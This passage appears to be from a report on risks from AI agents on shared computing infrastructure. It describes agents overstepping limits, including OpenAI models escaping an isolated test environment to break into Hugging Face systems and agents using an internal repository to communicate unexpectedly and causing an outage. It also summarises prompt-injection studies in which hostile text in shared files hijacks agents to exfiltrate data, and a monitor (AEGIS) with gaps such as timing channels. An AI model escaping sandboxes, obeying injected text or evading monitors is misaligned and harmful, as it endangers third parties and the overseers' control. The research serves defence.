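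SCAgent's success on phones is weak evidence of how well such a system would do in a cloud. A spying app always runs on the same device as its victim, and a phone normally has one app in the foreground, so SCAgent never had to find a host or pick one tenant out of many. It also used only readings and delays that the operating system makes available to ordinary apps. Xu and colleagues excluded attacks that directly examine a processor's caches, and note that covering them would require different measurements and checks.

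The study still weakens the objection that side-channel attacks take too much expertise. Finding a useful signal and learning to interpret it used to take specialists a lot of work, and SCAgent automated much of both tasks.

### Agents hijacked through what they read

Prompt injection can turn an honest owner's agent into an attacker. The models Pirch and colleagues tested carried out most of the attacks without objection, though some attacks needed rewording.

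An attacker can deliver the hostile text through shared equipment. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, studied research clusters, where jobs from different users often run on one machine and can read the same folder of temporary files. Text that one user leaves in that folder can take over another user's agent. The agent already has its user's credentials and can open all of that user's projects, so it breaks no access rule when it reads them for the attacker. In a controlled test, this attack and three others all hijacked the target agent and sent out data.

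The researchers also built a monitor, AEGIS, that compares what an agent does with what its task requires. On real hardware, it detected each of the four attacks in all three trials, typically within half a second. By then the agent had sent out only 50 to 519 bytes, but that is enough for a password. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six ordinary workflows. Strict sandboxing alone detected only two of the four attacks. Since the same researchers wrote the attacks and the monitor, AEGIS may do worse against attacks they did not anticipate.

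None of the four attacks used a side channel. AEGIS records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts and the connections it makes, so it isn't designed to detect what an agent learns from timing.

An attacker who hijacks an agent could in principle use it to run code on hardware shared with other tenants. The provider's checks on new customers wouldn't prevent this, because the account belongs to an honest customer. But the agent would still have to be on a useful host, and the attacker would have to run a difficult attack there, possibly for hours. No published study seems to have demonstrated the whole sequence. The attacker can usually take the data of the agent's own user immediately, and will often have no reason to attack other tenants.

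### Agents that overstep

An agent can also cause harm without a malicious person involved if it treats a security barrier as an obstacle to its task. In July 2026, OpenAI models trying to solve a security test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that agents can reach third parties' systems without anyone intending it, although it was not a co-residency attack.

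Earlier events at OpenAI also involved shared infrastructure. In May, its agents used an internal software repository in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same service and caused an outage. These agents all belonged to one company, so no tenant attacked another. But the events show that agents can find ways to use a shared service that its operators did not plan for, and can disrupt it for others.

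An agent that oversteps its limits is unlikely to choose a side channel. Most tasks don't require a neighbor's secrets, and using an exposed credential or a software fault is usually quicker. The agent could more easily slow its neighbors by accident, by running a heavy job.

### The public record

Papers that discuss side-channel attacks between agents treat them as a possibility or test them in a laboratory. Forough and colleagues include a compromised neighbor among the attackers that designers of a defense should consider. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when a shared GPU prepares several agents' document searches together, the timing could reveal something about the other agents' queries. Neither paper describes an actual incident. Fu and colleagues attacked their own agent, which ran on research machines and only simulated its actions.

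A real attack could have appeared in the news or in a company's private records without reaching the research literature. It could also have gone unnoticed, because the victim would see no unusual login during the attack. If someone later used a stolen password, little evidence would link the theft to another tenant on the same host.
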